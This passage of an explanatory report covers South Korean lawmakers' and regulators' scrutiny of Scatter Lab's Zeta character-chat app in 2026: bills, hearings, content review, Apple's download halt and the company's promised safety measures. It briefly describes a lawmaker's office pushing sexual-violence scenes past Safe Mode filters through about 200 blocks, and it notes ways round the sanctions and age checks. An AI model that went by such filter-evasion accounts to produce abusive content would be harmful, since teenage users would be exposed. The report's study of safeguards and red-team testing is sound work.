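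Scatter Lab sets out the opposing view in its usage policy. It describes everyone on Zeta as both storyteller and reader, calls making stories one of the basic joys of being human, and argues that creators' autonomy deserves protection alongside social responsibility. This argument has merit beyond the company's commercial interest. Teenagers wrote fan fiction and acted out invented adventures with friends long before Zeta, and plenty of it was dark or romantic. Zeta users can also change a scene they dislike, which might make it less upsetting than a film. Asia Economy's reporter found that they can edit the character's lines as well as their own, or have the AI write a reply again.

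Interactivity could make a scene more intense or easier to manage, and the effect may well differ from person to person. A fair experiment would have some people read a scene and others play it, then compare how the two groups felt immediately afterwards and some weeks later. Researchers could not ethically use sexual scenes with minors, but they could use frightening or romantic scenes instead, or study adults.

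Lee's argument seems more convincing on attachment than on intensity, because a character who responds to the user and never leaves has no real counterpart in a novel. Scatter Lab's argument seems good enough to defend a possessive gang boss or a quarrelling couple in Safe Mode. It doesn't cover the scenes that Hwang's office obtained, and the company didn't try to defend those as fiction. Scatter Lab also might not welcome the full comparison with films, because films get their latitude under a system in which someone other than the producer decides the age rating. An outside body could at least rate Zeta's most popular plots and test Safe Mode with accounts set up as if by teenagers.

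## Official scrutiny and the company's safety measures

For Zeta's first two and a half years, Scatter Lab alone decided how to protect its teenage users. In October 2026, lawmakers discussed the app in their yearly audit. Within six weeks, the content review commission had notified the company of a formal review, and Apple had stopped offering Zeta to new iPhone users.

### Early filters and a gap in the law

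Besides its keyword filter and three-strikes rule, Scatter Lab had models to detect abusive conversations and an emergency response system by October 2024. Asia Economy listed these measures but did not report how many messages the filters stopped or how many users the rule affected. Outsiders could not tell how well the measures worked until journalists and lawmakers' offices tried the app themselves.

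The law gave regulators more power over Scatter Lab's data than over the stories on its app. The Star's *AI chatbot that simulates intimacy growing in popularity among South Korean teens* (2025) reports that regulators could fine the company and order a full audit after the Lee Luda affair.

The Youth Protection Act already allowed the authorities to declare online material harmful to minors when Lee Sun-goo told Moon that no framework covered sexualised roleplay. The content review commission turned to that power in 2026.

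Lawmakers first tried to question the company in autumn 2025. The National Assembly's science and broadcasting committee called chief executive Kim Jong-yoon as a witness over concerns that teenagers could encounter sexual or violent conversations on Zeta. The hearing broke down before anyone could question Kim, 이 reports.

### Jo In-cheol's bills

On 22 June 2026, Democratic Party lawmaker Jo In-cheol announced two bills on children and AI, according to *Lawmaker pushes bill to shield children from AI chatbot dangers* (Yang, 2026). One would amend the AI Basic Act, the country's general law on AI, to classify children and teenagers as a vulnerable group that the government's national AI plan must protect.

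The other would amend the law on information networks, and it matters more for Zeta because it puts duties on chatbot companies. Companies would have to verify users' ages and identities, and get a guardian's consent before a minor uses the service. They would also have to restrict how and for how long a minor uses it if the minor or the guardian asked. They would have to give users records of their conversations, run a reporting system for risks such as self-harm and sexual exploitation, and remove such content.

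김 (2026) reports in *친구처럼 다가온 'AI 캐릭터챗'…청소년 지킬 '보호자'는 어디에* that the committee took up the bills on 8 September. The bills would not specify what a character may say to a 15-year-old. 김 points out that South Korea has no common standard for this, so each company sets its own.

The media commission (방송미디어통신위원회, the Korea Media Communications Commission), which regulates broadcasting and online services, plans to build a filter from data officials have gathered while reviewing material harmful to minors. It would offer the filter as a module that companies can add to their services. Kim Hye-sook, who heads the commission's AI user protection division, told 김 that companies may want to block harmful material but struggle to define it. A shared filter would help small firms, though data from past reviews may be of little use in detecting a long story that gradually turns abusive.

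The commission is also considering an age check that would tell a company only whether a user is an adult or a minor, without sharing the user's name or date of birth. Scatter Lab, whose earlier scandal concerned personal data, could then check users' ages more safely than by collecting identity documents.

### The October hearing

The science and broadcasting committee questioned the media commission on 12 October. Lee Ju-hee, also of the Democratic Party, used Zeta as the main example and called for age checks, guardian consent, limits on playing time and a procedure for handling dangerous conversations. Kim Jong-cheol, the commission's chair, agreed in principle and promised to work with other ministries on changing either the network law or the AI Basic Act, according to 안 and 서, but gave no date. Jo's bills would amend the same two laws.

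Kim Sun-min of the Rebuilding Korea Party asked the chair whether the commission had ever checked that the apps' safeguards worked. The chair cited no checks and conceded there had been blind spots in protecting children and teenagers.

Kim Sun-min then raised the backlog of complaints about AI character chat. Of 119 complaints, 76 were still under review. Some had been waiting for 494 days, since early June 2025, three months before Moon's article. 안 and 서 don't report what the complaints alleged or how many concerned Zeta. The delay is still troubling because complaints are one of the few ways outsiders can learn what happened in a conversation.

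The lawmaker asked for a deadline for deciding complaints and for a register of character-chat operators, backed by inspections and penalties. Kim Sun-min wanted the plan to include foreign companies and told the media commission to report back before the audit ended. Registration would give the regulator a list of operators to inspect, though it wouldn't make any story safer by itself. If the regulator could enforce it abroad, teenagers would also find it harder to move from a supervised Korean app to an unsupervised foreign one.

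Kim Sun-min also wanted industry guidelines to state which ages they protect and how much use is too much. Hwang Yong-suk, who chairs the new-technology subcommittee of an industry body, the Korea Internet Self-governance Organization, agreed to put the request to the organization's policy committee.

Scatter Lab's chief executive, Kim Jong-yoon, did not attend, giving notice of a trip abroad. Kim later gave notice of absence from the education committee's hearing on 23 October as well, citing a forum in Japan. Lawmakers had by then called Kim three times in two years without getting to ask a question. The Assembly itself was responsible for the first failure, but in 2026 the committees had to rely on the company's written answers and press releases.

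### Limits on time, money and repeated attempts

Scatter Lab announced its limits for teenagers on the day Kim was due to testify. The default limits will be three hours of play a day and 100,000 won (roughly $70) of spending a month. The app will suggest a break as the time runs out, then block further play, according to 이. The company said it had studied other digital services and consulted ministries and the industry.

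Wrtn had announced the same two limits for its rival app Crack a month earlier, to start in early 2027. Unlike Zeta users, Crack users can go over them if a guardian verifies their identity and agrees.

The three-hour daily limit still allows about 90 hours of use a month, and it does not restrict what users do in that time. Park Hyung-bin, who teaches ethics education at Seoul National University of Education, told Kim that teenagers need age-appropriate safety standards and education in judging AI for themselves, rather than an outright ban.

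Scatter Lab introduced its content measures in response to Hwang Jung-a, whose office had obtained scenes of sexual violence in Safe Mode. The company told Hwang that it had strengthened its detection of harmful dialogue and would extend the fix to all Safe Mode users by 18 October. It also introduced escalating sanctions. If the filter keeps blocking messages in the same scenario, the app first warns the player, then suspends the conversation, and finally resets it, 강 reports.

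These steps would have interrupted the office's test, which continued through about 200 blocks. But they are mild. At the last step, the player loses the story so far, and 강 mentions no account suspension. Because the count applies to one scenario, a determined player could presumably start again with another character. A mild penalty does limit the harm from filter mistakes, since a player whose harmless story trips a filter loses a conversation rather than an account.

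Scatter Lab promised that in the last quarter of 2026 it would change the writing model itself to adapt scenes to the player's age and refuse requests to get around the filter. A new detector would consider the context of a conversation, which could catch abuse spread across many messages that don't look forbidden individually. The company also promised age ratings for content and monthly red-team checks, in which testers try to make the safeguards fail.

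Monthly testing is probably the most useful of these promises, because Scatter Lab regularly retrains its model and a safeguard that worked before retraining may fail afterward. 강 doesn't report who will do the testing or whether anyone outside the company will see the results. If Scatter Lab keeps the results private, the public will still depend on lawmakers' offices for evidence.

Hwang, a lawmaker, thanked the company for admitting the problem and acting quickly, and promised to keep checking. Hwang also urged the government to advise start-ups on AI safety so that it doesn't hold them back later.

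### The youth-harmful media review

At its meeting with 15 operators on 21 October, the content review commission asked for separate areas for adult material, age checks by phone, labels marking adult material as harmful to youth, filters on both what users type and what the AI writes, and better ways to report problems. According to 박, the commission also asked operators to keep checking that users couldn't get around the age limits, even where identity checks existed. The operators accepted the need to protect teenagers but said that, as start-ups, they had limited staff and resources.

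이 reports that by 17 November the commission was collecting responses to the advance notices it had sent Scatter Lab and other operators, and that it intended to consider the cases together. The press had reported no decision by early December 2026.

A designation would make some of October's requests legally binding. Under the Youth Protection Act, a provider of designated material must label it, check the age and identity of anyone who wants to use it, and keep it from youths. The Act defines youths as people under 19, except those who turn 19 during the current calendar year.

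The effect on Zeta would depend on what the commission designates. If it designated the whole app, Scatter Lab would have to bar teenagers, making a three-hour limit for them pointless. If it designated only particular characters or images, the company could put those behind the adult identity check and keep the rest of Safe Mode open to teenagers. Neither 박 nor 이 reports which option the commission is considering. 박 reports that the commission planned to examine how harmful each service was and whether its age restrictions worked, which suggests that a company with effective controls could expect better treatment.

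Designating individual plots would still leave Scatter Lab's filters to deal with the kind of dialogue that Hwang's office found, because the scene takes shape only during play.

### Apple stops new downloads

New downloads of Zeta from Apple's App Store stopped on 7 November, but people who already had the app could keep using it, reinstall it and renew subscriptions, according to 이. The halt therefore changed little for teenagers already using Zeta on iPhones.

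Apple has not told Scatter Lab the exact reason for the stop. Scatter Lab believes it has to do with standards for protecting users in markets outside South Korea. Similar apps, including PolyBuzz, Tipsy Chat and Chai, had disappeared from Apple's store in several countries in October, according to data published by the roleplay company RolePlaya. Nobody has confirmed that Apple removed them as a penalty.

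One possible reason is Apple's 16 October change to its review guidelines. Apple spelled out developers' duty to prevent and delete AI-generated sexual images of people who had not consented, and warned that it could remove apps without adequate protection. Zeta generates pictures, so the rule could apply to it, but no report links the app to such images. PolyBuzz also reportedly disappeared on 15 October, the day before the change.

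Apple's new age rule is a less likely cause of Zeta's disappearance. Since 16 November, apps whose virtual companions exchange sexual or romantic content with users must be rated at least 18+. Zeta disappeared nine days before the rule took effect, and developers have until 12 January 2027 to declare such features. Crack was still on sale on 11 November, though Wrtn has since decided to raise the app's iPhone rating from 15+ to 18+.

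Whatever caused the stop, the rule will be hard for Zeta to avoid if the app returns, because the rule covers romance as well as sex. Safe Mode is less strict and allows teenagers love stories. Scatter Lab would have to accept an adult rating on iPhones or remove romance, a large part of the app's appeal, from the iPhone version.

### The safety team and the state of the promises

On 17 November Scatter Lab set up a "Trust & Safety" team, led directly by Kim Jong-yoon, to cover policy, technology and operations, Edaily reported. The company also said it would assign half of its main AI developers to models that check content and conversations. That is a large commitment for a start-up, and more concrete than the new team, because it takes developers away from making the stories more engaging.

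Several of the plans match the content review commission's requests. Scatter Lab will check each plot when its creator writes it, when it is released and when the app displays it to players. AI models will review the text and images and give each plot an age rating. A separate model will monitor the conversations, and staff will use user reports and regular samples to correct the rules and the models.

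| Measure | Status at the last report |
|---|---|
| Abuse-detection models, keyword filter, three-strikes rule | Announced as in place in October 2024 |
| Safe Mode by default, identity check for Unlimited Mode | Running |
| Notice that the character is an AI, counselling referral after repeated mentions of suicide or self-harm | Running |
| Stronger detection in Safe Mode, stepped sanctions | Introduced, with rollout due by 18 October 2026 |
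| Safety team under the chief executive | Set up on 17 November 2026 |
| Changes to the writing model, context-sensitive detector, monthly red-team checks | Promised for the last quarter of 2026 |
| Age ratings for plots | Promised for the last quarter of 2026 |
| Three hours a day and 100,000 won a month for teenagers | Promised by the end of 2026, in South Korea only |
| Periodic reminders that the character is an AI | Promised, no date reported |

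Scatter Lab is the only source for the claim that the measures listed as running are in place. By early December, the press had not reported that the promised measures had started, and no one outside the company has tested Safe Mode since the October fixes. The limits on time and spending will not apply to teenagers in Japan and the United States.

### False ages, the web version and parents

Scatter Lab's plans, as 이 describes them, leave out one of the content review commission's main requests, to stop relying on ages that users type in. The identity check is for Unlimited Mode, so someone who stays in Safe Mode but claims to be 25 may never have to take it, and could then avoid the time limit, the spending limit and any age rating on a plot.

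The new limits might encourage teenagers to lie about their age. Until now, those aged 14 or over have gained very little by lying, but once the limits start, a false birth year could give them unlimited hours on the app. The company's count of teenagers would then fall even if none of them left. Scatter Lab could avoid this by applying the limits to everyone it hasn't verified as an adult, as it already does with Safe Mode, though this would annoy adults who don't want to prove their age.

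The limits may also cover some legal adults. Edaily reports that they apply to users aged 19 and under, so a 19-year-old could be old enough for Unlimited Mode and still have a three-hour limit.

Web access weakens Apple's measures more than Scatter Lab's. An 18+ rating in the App Store doesn't apply to Zeta's website, where Scatter Lab directs new iPhone users. The company could enforce its own limits on the web by counting hours per account, but a teenager might open a second account. According to 이, critics similarly argue that raising an app's age rating leaves the operator to deal with web access, users' real ages and harmful replies.

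Parents have almost no part in Zeta's announced measures. 이 and 강 mention no parental account, no activity report and no way for a parent to lower the three-hour limit. 이 calls that limit a "default", which may mean that someone can change it, but doesn't say who. Jo's bill, by contrast, would require a guardian's consent before a minor could use the service.

Little is on record from parents. The accounts of the October hearing quote no parent or parents' group and don't identify who filed the 119 complaints. This may mean that few parents have complained, or that few know what their children do on the app.

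Giving parents more control can also reduce teenagers' privacy. In the Green Umbrella survey that Yang cites, 49.5 percent of young people said they felt understood by AI, and some of them may tell a character things they would hide at home. Parents can limit hours or spending without reading any conversations. Jo's bill would give conversation records to users, and Yang doesn't mention a right for guardians to see them.
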